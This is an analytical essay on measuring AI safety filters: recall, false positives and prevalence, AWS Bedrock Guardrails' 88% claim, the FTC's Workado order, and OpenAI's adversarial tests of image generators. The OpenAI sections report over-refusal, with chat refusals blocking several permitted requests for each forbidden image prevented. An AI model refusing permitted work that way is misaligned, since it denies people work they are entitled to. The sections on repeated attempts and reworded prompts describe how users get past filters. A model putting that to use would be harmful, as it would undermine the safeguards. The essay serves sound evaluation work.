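Real classifiers catch a larger share of harmful content in some categories than in others. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a guard model for reviewing text conversations. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, the model caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall, but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. One version of the small Polish model from Wróbel and colleagues had a recall of about 81% on a mixed test set. Another version, trained on more data, had a recall of only 56% on the collection that is 97% crime. That collection's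 prompts also resemble attempts to trick a chatbot, so the mix of categories may not explain the whole difference.

An earlier release of the model had 70% recall on the crime collection but raised too many false alarms about crime. Correcting the threshold raised precision on real users' prompts from 67% to 78% but lowered recall on the crime collection to 56%, so a developer who looked only at that collection would have rejected the change.

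The false positive rate likewise depends on the mix of harmless images. Suppose a filter wrongly stops 1% of everyday photographs and 20% of harmless medical pictures. If 5% of a service's harmless images are medical and the rest are everyday photographs, the overall false positive rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%. On a forum for doctors where 60% of the harmless images are medical, the rate is 12.4%. With a recall of 88% and a prevalence of 0.1%, precision on that forum would be about 0.7%.

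### Harder and newer images within a category

Publishing recall for each category solves only part of the problem, because some images within a category are harder to classify than others. Suppose a filter catches 95% of blatantly violent images and 55% of borderline ones. If three-quarters of the violent images in the test are blatant, its recall for violence is 85%, as in the table. If only 30% of the violent images in real traffic are blatant, its recall there is 67%. That would lower overall recall for the equal mix from 80% to 75.5%, even if the shares of the four categories stayed the same.

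Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable", although it notes that they can vary in practice. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, argue that the conditions for stability are rarely met. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and a test makes most of its mistakes near the cut-off. For example, a pregnancy test would look better at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or clearly not, than in a wider population that includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

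They give a hypothetical example of a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. One study compared infected hospital patients with people attending an orthopaedic clinic, and reported that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. Another study, in the general population, reported a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. The doctor expects 10% of patients to be infected. The precision formula gives 78% with the first study's figures and 50% with the second's. Correcting for prevalence therefore isn't enough if the recall and false positive rate came from unusually clear cases.

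A test set of obvious gore and obviously harmless pictures would likewise make an image filter look more accurate than it is on real traffic. But a test can also be harder than real traffic. Adversarial prompts may be harder to catch than anything most users type, in which case the filter's recall on ordinary harmful requests would be higher than the published figure.

The same model's recall can vary widely between test sets. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports results for Llama Guard, the original text-only version of Meta's guard model, on six public collections of prompts. Llama Guard missed between 16.5% and 61.0% of the harmful prompts, depending on the collection, so its recall ranged from 39% to 83.5%. The collections also use different labelling rules, so harder prompts probably explain only part of the gap.

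New images have a similar effect. A new image generator might produce violent scenes in a style the classifier was not trained on, or an extremist group might design a new emblem. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes global covariate shift, which affects the whole population, from local covariate shift, which affects only some regions of it. The emblem would be a local shift, so recall for hate might fall while recall for nudity stayed the same. If hate made up 5% of the harmful images, overall recall would hardly change.

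### Repeated attempts

Percentages per attempt also understate a persistent user's chance of getting a harmful image. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance h of producing one that reaches the user, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − h)^k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to repeated attacks on chatbots. If h is 1%, a user who makes 50 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, of getting at least one harmful image.

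Real attempts are not independent. A prompt filter will usually give the same text the same score, so resending a blocked prompt achieves little. In an extreme case, 1% of prompts always work and the rest never do. The average is still 1% per attempt, but a user who picks one prompt at random and sends it 50 times has a 1% chance of success, not the 40% that independent attempts would give. If half of all prompts have a 2% chance of working each time and the other half never work, the user's chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 32%.

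The chance can also be higher than 40%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calculates the chance that at least one prompt in a list works by multiplying together each prompt's chance of failing and subtracting the product from 1. If one prompt in a list of 50 works half the time and the others never work, the average is again 1%, but sending the whole list gives a 50% chance of a harmful image. Users can also raise the chance by rewording a prompt after a block, and once one works, they can reuse it or post it online. Suspending accounts lowers the chance by cutting off a user after a few tries.

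The expected number of harmful images is the same whether successful attempts are independent or clustered. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful image, the expected number is 0.5 in 50 attempts and 10,000 in a million.

A test can also find no harmful images even though real traffic would produce many. If the true rate were 0.3%, a test of 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 5% chance of finding none, but a million attempts would produce about 3,000. Jones and colleagues, who worked with text models, tried to predict rare failures by estimating how likely each test query was to cause one and extrapolating from the riskiest. In one comparison, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. However, they drew both sets of queries from the same source and did not study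 what happens when users' requests differ from the testers'.

The arithmetic shows that a test result may not carry over to real traffic, but not how large the difference would be. The category recalls in the examples are invented, and a filter that caught 80% in every category would still catch 80% under any mix. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of medical diagnostic tests, in which sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in only about one in three. Measuring the difference for an image filter requires labelled samples from the service's own traffic.

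## Amazon's 88 percent claim, published without its test

Customers can do this arithmetic only if a vendor publishes its filter's error rates and describes the test set. AWS has done neither for the image filter in Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safety filters for applications built on Bedrock. It has published only one figure, 88%, and has described it in two different ways.

AWS made the filter generally available on 28 March 2025. It said the safeguards help customers "block up to 88% of harmful multi modal content", meaning text and images, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025). The same figure is in the title of AWS's longer launch post and on its product page. In April, AWS instead claimed "up to 88% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*. The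 trade publication Enterprise AI World repeated the April claim and attributed it to AWS.

### Blocking 88% and being 88% accurate

The March claim describes recall, while accuracy also counts the harmless items that the filter correctly lets through. On a balanced test set, where half the items are harmful:

accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) ÷ 2

For an accuracy of 88%, recall has to be 76 percentage points higher than the false positive rate. Very different filters meet that condition.

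| Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 0% | 88% |
| 82% | 6% | 88% |
| 88% | 12% | 88% |
| 100% | 24% | 88% |

The filter in the top row misses almost a quarter of harmful images but never blocks a harmless one. The filter in the bottom row catches every harmful image but also blocks almost a quarter of harmless ones, which would make it useless for most photo-sharing apps.

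The range can be even wider on an unbalanced set. If 80% of the items are harmful, an accuracy of 88% could mean a recall of 85% with no false positives, or a recall of 100% with a false positive rate of 60%. Recall doesn't determine accuracy either. On a balanced set, a filter with 88% recall could have an accuracy anywhere from 44% to 94%.

Both of AWS's statements could still be true of the same test. If every item in the test set was harmful, accuracy and recall would be the same number, but the test could not have measured false positives. The two would also match if the false positive rate were 12%. Or AWS may have used "accuracy" loosely in April, as people often do.

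That June, AWS gave more precise figures for a newer version of its text filter. *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) reported over 78% recall and over 88% balanced accuracy across 14 languages. AWS computes balanced accuracy with the formula above, whatever the mix of the test set, so these figures imply a false positive rate of about 2%. The repeated 88% is probably a coincidence. But a reader who mistook the balanced accuracy for a block rate would expect the text filter to miss 12% of harmful content, when it may miss as much as 22%.

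### What AWS left out

The March announcement refers readers to the launch post, the technical documentation and the product page. The launch post, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails image content filters provide industry-leading safeguards* (2025), explains how to set up a filter but doesn't describe the test behind the figure. The product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, and the AWS documentation for the image filter don't describe it either.

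Customers don't know how many items AWS tested or where they came from. With 100 harmful items, a measured recall of 88% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points; with 1,000, it would be about 2. AWS says the filter handles ordinary photographs, AI-generated images, memes, charts, and images combined with text, but not which of these it tested. "Multimodal content" might also include plain text, in which case the figure would partly reflect the text filter. According to the AWS launch post, the 88% also covers prompt attacks. These are attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and they can arrive in an image that shows nothing harmful.

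AWS also doesn't say who labelled the items, what filter strength it used, how many harmless items the filter blocked or how recall varied between categories.

"Up to" could refer to the best category, the strictest setting or the best of several test sets. Suppose a filter blocks 88% of sexual images, 75% of violent ones, 70% of hateful ones and 50% of those showing misconduct. It blocks "up to 88%" of harmful images, but only 71% of an equal mix of the four categories.

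AWS's posts do include demonstrations. In the launch post, the filter blocks one uploaded image for violence. In April, AWS showed the misconduct filter blocking two requests. One paired a diagram of ways to bypass network security with a prompt asking how to implement them, and the other asked for similar instructions in text alone. But AWS had turned on text checking as well as image checking, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the filter would have blocked the diagram with a harmless prompt.

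For some other products, AWS publishes this kind of detail in documents called AI Service Cards. When it introduced the cards in an earlier post, AWS said they give example results on a dataset that represents a common use, and encouraged customers to also test on their own data. The products that got cards in December 2024 included the image generators Nova Canvas and Titan (AWS, 2024). AWS does not appear to have published a card for Guardrails. The Nova Canvas figure of 98.8% has limits, but AWS did give the approximate size of the collection behind it and report how many harmless prompts passed.

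### How a customer's settings change the result

Image filtering is off by default, and customers who turn it on choose a strength for each category. The filter rates its confidence that an item is harmful as none, low, medium or high, and the strength determines which ratings it blocks, as AWS explains in *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A lower strength requires higher confidence, so a strength of Low blocks only items that the filter classifies as harmful with high confidence.

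The violent image in the launch post got a medium grade, so only customers using the Medium or High strength would have blocked it.

The next table uses invented counts for 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless images.

| Strength | Confidence grades blocked | Harmful, blocked | Harmless, blocked | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No filtering | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Low | High | 550 | 10 | 55% | 77% |
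| Medium | High, medium | 800 | 40 | 80% | 88% |
| High | High, medium, low | 880 | 140 | 88% | 87% |

The vendor could truthfully advertise that this filter blocks up to 88% of harmful images and that it is up to 88% accurate, but the filter does not reach both figures at any one setting.

According to AWS, customers who filter both text and images in a category must use the same strength for both. A newspaper that wants to allow written accounts of a war but strictly filter pictures of it would need a workaround. The filter accepts only PNG and JPEG files of up to 4 MB, so an app has to convert images that users upload in other formats.

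Recall also depends on location, because London and some other regions have a preview version of the image filter that lacks the misconduct category. If the full filter caught 88% of harmful images in every category, and a fifth of a customer's harmful images showed misconduct, the preview version's recall would be about 70%, unless it caught some of the misconduct images under another category. The 100-word limit on text in images could also lower recall for screenshots and scanned pages.

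AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether its image filters work with image generation models. The page on image filters has sample code for using them with such models, but *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* says these models don't support guardrails. A customer should check that the filter runs on generated pictures before relying on any block rate.

### The earlier claim of 85% more

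AWS released the original, text-only Guardrails in April 2024. Its announcement, *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock now available with new safety filters*, said customers could block "as much as 85% more harmful content" than the protection built into "some foundation models" on Bedrock. Unlike the 88 percent figure, this one is relative, and AWS did not name the models or give their block rates.

If a model refuses 20% of harmful requests by itself, blocking 85% more would raise the total to 37%. If it refuses 50%, the total would be 92.5%. A model that already refuses more than about 54% can't improve by 85%, because the total would exceed 100%, so the comparison must involve a fairly weak model. AWS may instead have meant that Guardrails stops 85% of the harmful requests the model lets through. In that case, the model that refuses 20% would reach 88%.

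At least one news report left out the comparison with the model. Anirban Ghoshal wrote in 2024 that, according to the company, Guardrails could block "up to 85% of harmful content". Readers of that report might mistake the 88% figure published a year later for an improvement of three percentage points. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 2024 figure compares text filtering with a model's own refusals, while the 2025 figure covers images and has no stated baseline.

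AWS's later figures for the text filter are similarly ambiguous. In June 2025, AWS said the new version improved recall "by more than 15%". A recall of 60%, for example, would rise to more than 69% if the increase is relative, or to more than 75% if it is in percentage points.

### What AWS lets customers check

AWS presents 88% as a maximum and doesn't promise it to any particular customer. Customers can check their own results with a monitoring mode, which AWS announced in April 2025 and which reports what a guardrail would have done without blocking anything. They can also send images straight to the filter without paying for a chatbot or image generator to respond. At the default limit of 25 images per second, testing 10,000 images would take about seven minutes, although labelling them would take much longer.

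AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* advises customers to benchmark different configurations. AWS recommends testing them on labelled examples of safe, harmful and borderline content, and it supplies a short script that calculates recall, the false positive rate and balanced accuracy. AWS's own claim about images includes none of these figures. For customers without labels, AWS suggests using a language model to judge the results, but the test would then treat that model's mistakes as correct labels.

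These tools help a company that already has a Bedrock account and suitable images. They are less useful to someone comparing vendors before buying. A customer's result also can't confirm AWS's figure, because nobody outside AWS can recreate the original test.

### The Workado case

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, settled a case with Workado over a similar figure. Workado had advertised 98.3% accuracy for a tool that estimated whether AI had written a text.

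According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built or tested the model inside the tool. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from the students' test on academic text. Workado's customers mostly checked marketing copy and other everyday writing. On non-academic text, the best accuracy the students had published was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

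The FTC's press release in April 2025 confused recall with accuracy. It gave the tool's "accuracy rate" on general content as 53%, and an FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", but the 53.2% figure is recall. If it and the 74.5% accuracy came from the same balanced test, the tool wrongly flagged only about 4% of human writing, whereas a coin toss would flag half. The tool therefore did better than the press release suggested, though still far worse than advertised.

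Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The final order, the FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025, bars it from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The company must keep the test data, records of its source and the number of items in each class, and its reasons for choosing the metrics. It must also keep records of how it prevented overlap between training and test data and why the test data suits the product's expected uses. The order also mentions confusion matrices, tables of the four counts needed to calculate recall and the false positive rate. According to an FTC note, each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

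The order binds only Workado and covers only products that detect AI-generated content, so it sets no rule for safety filters. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell says that evidence standards for AI performance claims are still developing, but will probably require information about testing and training. The case still suggests what the FTC would ask for. AWS may well have all of that information on file for its 88% figure, and there is no evidence that the figure is wrong. Workado's 98.3% also came from a real test, but on a different kind of text from what its customers submitted. Customers can't rule out a similar mismatch for AWS's figure without knowing what was in the test.

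The FTC's proposed order, described in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), would have required Workado to post a statement of the supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to the missing provision.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. EPIC (2025) cited an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its vendor advertised an accuracy of 76–83%, but a later study of 27,000 patients found an accuracy closer to 63%, and the algorithm missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. The FTC declined EPIC's request, saying the order's evidence requirements were enough. The FTC can demand to inspect Workado's records within ten days, but the order gives customers no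 right to see them.

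## Vendors' own tests with prompts written to produce forbidden images

OpenAI publishes much more about its image filters than AWS does about the one in Bedrock. Three OpenAI system cards, from March 2025, April 2026 and September 2026, report tests with adversarial prompts. Their percentages measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether the filters have improved.

### Safety and over-refusal in 2025

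OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator built into the chatbot model GPT-4o. OpenAI recruited outside testers, known as red teamers, to try to get around the generator's safeguards. It then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test with two scores. "Not_unsafe" is the share of cases without a forbidden output. "Not_overrefuse" is the share of cases in which the system did not refuse a request that OpenAI's rules allow.

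With only the prompt and output filters running, the system's rate of forbidden outputs was 4.5% (a safety score of 0.955) and its over-refusal rate was 5.9% (a score of 0.941). When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse requests before they reached the image generator, forbidden outputs fell to 2.9% (0.971), but over-refusals rose to 14.4% (0.856).

If both scores cover every conversation, chat refusals prevented 16 forbidden outputs per 1,000 conversations and added 85 over-refusals, or about five for each forbidden output prevented. The card doesn't specify which conversations each score covers. If only half the conversations contained a permitted request, and the over-refusal score covers only those, the ratio is between two and three to one. Whether this is a good trade depends on the harm prevented. Most people would probably accept five wrongly refused requests for something like a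 birthday card to prevent one realistic fake nude, but not to prevent one bloody cartoon.

OpenAI repeated the comparison on two other sets of prompts. One contained thousands of synthetic conversations, some with uploaded images, that OpenAI generated from its written policies. The other contained text prompts reflecting "real-world scenarios".

| Source of prompts | No forbidden output, filters only | No forbidden output, with chat refusals | No over-refusal, filters only | No over-refusal, with chat refusals |
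|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Synthetic conversations | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

OpenAI took the similar results on the first two sets as a sign that its policies worked consistently. The safety scores are close, but the filters' over-refusal rate was 10.1% on the synthetic conversations and 5.9% on the red teamers'.

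In the last row, the system unexpectedly produced more forbidden images from realistic prompts than from prompts meant to trick it. OpenAI says it included examples from across its safety categories to make the set representative of production. The set may therefore contain far more sensitive requests than ordinary traffic does, so the 7% shouldn't be read as the share of all ChatGPT images that broke the rules. OpenAI doesn't say in the card how many prompts there were or how it chose them. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an adversarial test as a worst case, because a plain request for something slightly against the rules may get past a filter more often than an elaborate trick.

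The trade-off also varied by subject. On 1,266 of the red teamers' examples about violence, abuse and hate, chat refusals cut forbidden outputs from 8.6% to 4.8% and raised over-refusals from 8.3% to 20.5%. On 364 examples about erotic content, forbidden outputs fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and over-refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI generally allows violence in art and fiction, and hateful symbols in a critical or educational context. The chat model may have refused so many permitted requests about violence because it has to infer that context from the conversation, before an image exists.

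The red teamers' set had only 25 examples for instructions on illicit activities, and the safety score was 0.999. A share of 25 examples can only change in steps of 0.04, so the score can't be a simple count. OpenAI may have averaged several attempts per example, or some calculation may have slightly reduced a perfect 1. Either way, 25 examples are too few to support a score with three decimal places.

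The 2025 card also gives precision and recall for one image classifier, which checks whether an uploaded photograph shows a child. OpenAI tuned it to label doubtful cases "child", because ChatGPT did not allow edits to realistic images of children at launch. On a test set of close to 4,000 images, 28% of which showed realistic children, it recognised 97% of the children with a precision of 80%. These figures imply about 270 false alarms among roughly 2,900 other images, a false positive rate of about 9%. If children appeared in 5% of a service's uploads and the other uploads resembled those in the test, precision would be about 35%, and many of the people unable to edit their photographs would be young-looking adults.

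### Three percentages from one run

In April 2026, OpenAI reported a larger and more detailed test of ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI ran 3,112 adversarial prompts in the standard mode, and an automated grader classified 685 of the resulting images (22.0%) as breaking the rules. Of those 685, the image filter layer would have caught 598 and the prompt filter layer 529. Together, the two layers would have caught 658 and missed 27.

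Subtraction gives the overlap between the two layers, which the card doesn't print.

| Forbidden images, standard mode | Prompt layer caught | Prompt layer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image layer caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image layer missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

All three headline percentages come from these counts:

- Image-layer recall is 598 ÷ 685, or 87.3%.
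- The recall of both layers together is 658 ÷ 685, or 96.1%.
- The safe output rate is (3,112 − 27) ÷ 3,112, or 99.1%.

The safe output rate also counts the 2,427 images that the grader considered harmless, so it would have been 78.0% with no filters.

The prompt layer adds less than its 77.2% recall might suggest, because the image layer also catches most of the same images. Of the 685 images, the prompt layer missed 156 and the image layer missed 87. If these misses were unrelated, both layers would have missed about 20 of the same images (87 × 156 ÷ 685). They both missed 27, so images that one layer misses are somewhat harder for the other as well. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore overstate how well the combination works.

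The count of 27 is also small enough for chance to matter. A true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.3% could plausibly produce it.

### Why thinking mode has lower recall and the same safety

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons about the request and can search the web before generating an image. On its first run through the 3,112 prompts, this mode produced so few forbidden images that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more. In 6,944 attempts, the grader found 464 forbidden images (6.7%). The filters caught 406 of them (87.5% recall) and missed 58, so the safe output rate was 99.2% (6,886 of 6,944).

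Recall was thus almost nine percentage points lower than in the standard mode, yet users would have seen about as many harmful images. The share of attempts that end with a harmful image is the share that produce one, multiplied by the share of those that the filters miss:

- Standard mode: 22.0% × 3.94% = 0.87%
- Thinking mode: 6.68% × 12.5% = 0.84%

OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture. The model probably does this most reliably when the request is obviously forbidden, which is also when filters catch it most easily, so the remaining requests are fewer and harder to catch. The results fit this explanation. The prompt layer's recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, while the image layer's fell only from 87.3% to 76.9%.

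A filter's recall can fall even if the filter doesn't change. Suppose that 500 prompts produce 100 blatantly forbidden images, of which the filter catches 98, and 20 subtle ones, of which it catches 10. Its recall is 108 ÷ 120, or 90%, and 12 harmful images get through. A better-trained generator then softens half of the blatant images enough that they are no longer forbidden, but none of the subtle ones. The filter now catches 49 of the 50 remaining blatant images and 10 of the 20 subtle ones, so its recall falls to 84%, although only 11 harmful images get through. A company that improved its generator this way would have to report a lower recall for its filter.

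Repeating prompts also weakens the comparison between modes. The 6,944 attempts don't divide evenly among the 3,112 prompts, so some prompts probably counted more often than others. Attempts at the same prompt also tend to succeed or fail together, so they give less information than 6,944 different prompts would.

### The automated grader

For the 2025 test, OpenAI mentions only an "autograder". According to the April 2026 card, the grader is a model that OpenAI runs with high reasoning effort, and its verdict is the consensus of ten judgements.

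Asking ten times removes some random error. If each verdict had an independent 80% chance of being right, at least six of the ten would be right about 97% of the time. But OpenAI doesn't say whether "consensus" means a majority. If all ten verdicts had to be "forbidden", the same grader would recognise only about 11% of the forbidden images.

Repetition can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time. If the grader can't recognise a new extremist emblem, it will probably pass the emblem ten times out of ten. The image is then left out of the count of forbidden images, so the filter's measured recall doesn't fall even if the filter missed the emblem too. This is a particular concern when the same company builds both the grader and the filter, since they may share training data and miss the same images. Suppose a test produces 700 forbidden images and the grader recognises 600 of them.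 If the filter catches 570 of those 600 but only 40 of the other 100, its measured recall is 95% and its true recall is 87%.

The grader can also make a filter look worse than it is. If the grader wrongly labels a harmless image as forbidden and the filter let that image through, the test records a miss. Mislabeling just 1% of harmless images would add about 25 false misses in the standard mode and about 65 in thinking mode. OpenAI reported 27 and 58 misses, so its results would look much the same if the filters had caught every forbidden image and the grader had mislabeled 1% of the harmless ones. That is an extreme case, and some of the misses are surely real. But false misses would lower recall more in thinking mode, because it had fewer forbidden images, so part of the gap between the modes may come from the grader.

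Neither 2026 card reports how often the grader agrees with people, which would help settle the matter. A team of people could review all 27 missed images, plus a sample of those the grader passed, in an afternoon or two.

OpenAI has also changed what counts as harmful. According to both 2026 cards, it moved from "a raw taxonomy-matching approach" to judging the real risk of a harmful output. An image that fits a forbidden category might now count as safe if it is unlikely to hurt anyone. This change could explain part of the rise from 97.1% safe in 2025 to 99.1% in 2026, separately from any effect of the different prompts.

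### Three outcomes in the September 2026 test

OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, published on 8 September 2026, sorts every adversarial prompt by outcome: a safe image, a block with no image, or a harmful image that the user would have seen. It no longer reports the recall of each layer. The card covers two new models, Sunburst and Flare, and retests Images 2.0 as a baseline.

The last column of the table shows blocked prompts as a share of blocked prompts plus harmful images shown. This column is not in the card.

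| Category | Model | Safe image | Blocked | Harmful image shown | Blocked ÷ (blocked + shown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| | Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% | 99% |
| | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% | 98% |
| Hate | Sunburst | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| | Flare | 89.5% | 10.1% | 0.36% | 97% |
| | Images 2.0 | 82.7% | 16.9% | 0.36% | 98% |
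| Violence and gore | Sunburst | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| | Flare | 85.9% | 12.2% | 1.93% | 86% |
| | Images 2.0 | 81.6% | 16.5% | 1.93% | 90% |
| Wrongdoing | Sunburst | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| | Flare | 87.3% | 9.4% | 3.27% | 74% |
| | Images 2.0 | 87.8% | 9.8% | 2.45% | 80% |
| All prompts | Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| | Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 93% |
| | Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 93% |

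On Sunburst, the ratio is about 99% for sexual content and 78% for wrongdoing, which covers violent and nonviolent crime. This ratio differs from the recall in the April card. In April, OpenAI let the generator finish every picture and counted only those that the grader judged harmful. In September, it counted an adversarial prompt as blocked if its moderation "blocked" the prompt and no image appeared. Some of those prompts might have produced harmless images, as most of the wrongdoing prompts that got through did, although the column heading, "Unsafe Generation Blocked", implies that all of them would have produced harmful ones. If half the blocked wrongdoing prompts would have produced harmless images, Sunburst's recall for wrongdoing would be 5.1 ÷ (5.1 + 2.86), or 64%.

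The gap between the categories is too large to dismiss, whatever the exact recall is. Nearly nine in ten sexual prompts are blocked, so preventing sexual images depends mostly on the filters. For wrongdoing prompts, the generator usually produces an acceptable image without the filters, which catch a smaller share of the harmful images that remain, perhaps because harmful diagrams and forged documents can look ordinary.

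The overall rate of 1.09% therefore also depends on OpenAI's choice of prompts. At Sunburst's rates for each category, a mix of 70% sexual, 15% violent, 5% hateful and 10% wrongdoing prompts would give 0.76% harmful images, while a mix of 10% sexual, 20% violent, 20% hateful and 50% wrongdoing prompts would give 1.68%.

### How few images separate the models

OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts each category contains, but the rounded percentages narrow down the possible totals. For wrongdoing, the rates of 2.86%, 3.27% and 2.45% fit 7, 8 and 6 harmful images out of 245. If so, the ratio of 78% is 25 ÷ 32, and with so few cases the true value could plausibly be between about 61% and 89%. For sexual content, the figures fit 1, 2 and 4 harmful images out of 193.

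Both new models showed harmful images for 0% of the extremism prompts, compared with 2.56% for Images 2.0. The other figures for Images 2.0 are 76.9% safe outcomes and 20.5% blocks. All three percentages fit a test of 39 prompts, with 30 safe outcomes, 8 blocks and 1 harmful image, so the improvement from 2.56% to zero is probably a difference of one image. A system that showed harmful images for 7% of extremism prompts would have about a 6% chance of showing none in 39 tries, so the test can't rule out a rate that high.

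OpenAI tests whether the differences between models could be due to chance. Because each model received the same prompts, OpenAI uses the McNemar test, which counts only the prompts where two models had different outcomes. If Sunburst showed a harmful image on four prompts where the baseline didn't, and the reverse happened on five, there would be no evidence that either model was safer. None of the differences in how often the models showed harmful images was significant at the usual 5% level, including the overall fall from 1.64% to 1.09%.

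Some other differences reached the 5% significance level. Both new models produced safe images more often than Images 2.0 and needed fewer blocks, overall and for hate. OpenAI made 60 such comparisons without adjusting for their number, and about three could reach that level by chance. Twelve did, so the pattern is probably real. The better-supported finding in the September card is therefore that the new generators more often turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture.

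OpenAI writes that minor regressions in the new models "are not statistically significant". That is accurate, but with 245 prompts, wrongdoing would have to get much worse before the test could detect the change.

### One product with two results

Images 2.0 appears in both 2026 cards. In April, its standard mode let through harmful images in 0.87% of attempts, and in September the rate for Images 2.0 was 1.64%.

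The September percentages fit a set of about 3,100 prompts, close to the 3,112 in April, so OpenAI may have used the same prompts again. If so, harder prompts don't explain the rise in harmful images from 27 to about 51, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference. The grader could have become stricter, or OpenAI could have altered the product or its filters between April and September. The September card omits the earlier figure and which mode of Images 2.0 OpenAI tested.

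Rates are worth comparing only within a single test. In the September test, which ran both models on the same prompts, Sunburst had a lower rate than Images 2.0. The latest figures from each model's own card are 1.09% for Sunburst and 0.87% for Images 2.0, which would make Sunburst, the newer model, look less safe. OpenAI says that its findings apply to "a fixed adversarial test set" and to the configurations it evaluated.

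### Permitted requests and ordinary traffic

Neither of the 2026 cards gives an over-refusal rate. This matters because in the 2025 results, the setting with the better safety score had more than twice as many over-refusals on the red teamers' prompts. Readers can't tell from the published figures whether the filters for Images 2.5 are more precise than those of 2025 or stop many more permitted requests.

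OpenAI could have reported how many of the 2,427 harmless images in the April test its filters would have blocked. That figure would have helped readers assess the image layer, but it would not have fully measured over-refusal, because the prompts asked for forbidden pictures and blocking such prompts is usually correct even when the resulting picture is harmless. Measuring over-refusal requires requests that the rules allow but that resemble forbidden ones, such as a battlefield scene for a history lesson or a diagram for a breast self-examination.

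Both cards also warn that the prompts don't represent production traffic. The 1.09% rate is therefore of little use for estimating how many harmful pictures ChatGPT produces. If one request in 1,000 resembled the test prompts and no other request produced a harmful image, ChatGPT would produce about 11 harmful images per million requests. If one in 50 resembled them, it would produce about 218. OpenAI doesn't publish what share of requests resemble the test prompts, and people looking for forbidden pictures may also write prompts unlike those in the test.

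### Dividing the credit between filter and model

A system's refusals can come from its filter or from the model behind it, and published results often combine the two. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated them for chatbots that accept images. This needs no extra testing, because a filter that blocks a request replaces the chatbot's answer with a fixed message. The researchers counted those messages, then counted the model's own refusals among the requests the filter passed.

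In one test of 100 harmful requests, the filter blocked 28 and the model refused another 34, so the filter accounted for 45% of the refusals. Across three test set-ups that would look identical in a table of results, the filter's share of refusals was 0%, 41–45% and 99%. In another comparison, the same chatbot refused all 100 requests with one filter and 91 with another. The first filter produced 99 of the 100 refusals and the second produced none of the 91, so a buyer who saw only the totals would have thought the second filter was nearly as good.

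Zhang and colleagues point out that this figure is the filter's share of refusals and doesn't measure how much harm the filter prevents. Without the filter, the model might have refused some of the blocked requests itself. To find out what a filter adds, a tester has to run the model without it.

OpenAI's April test of image generation shows how many safe outcomes depended on the filters. The filters were needed for 658 of the 3,085 safe outcomes in standard mode (21%) and 406 of the 6,886 in thinking mode (6%). In the other cases, the generator produced a harmless image. The September test suggests a similar split overall, but with large differences between categories. Blocks made up about 90% of Sunburst's safe outcomes for sexual prompts and about 11% for wrongdoing. The September shares may overstate the filters' contribution, since some of the blocked prompts would have led to harmless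 images.

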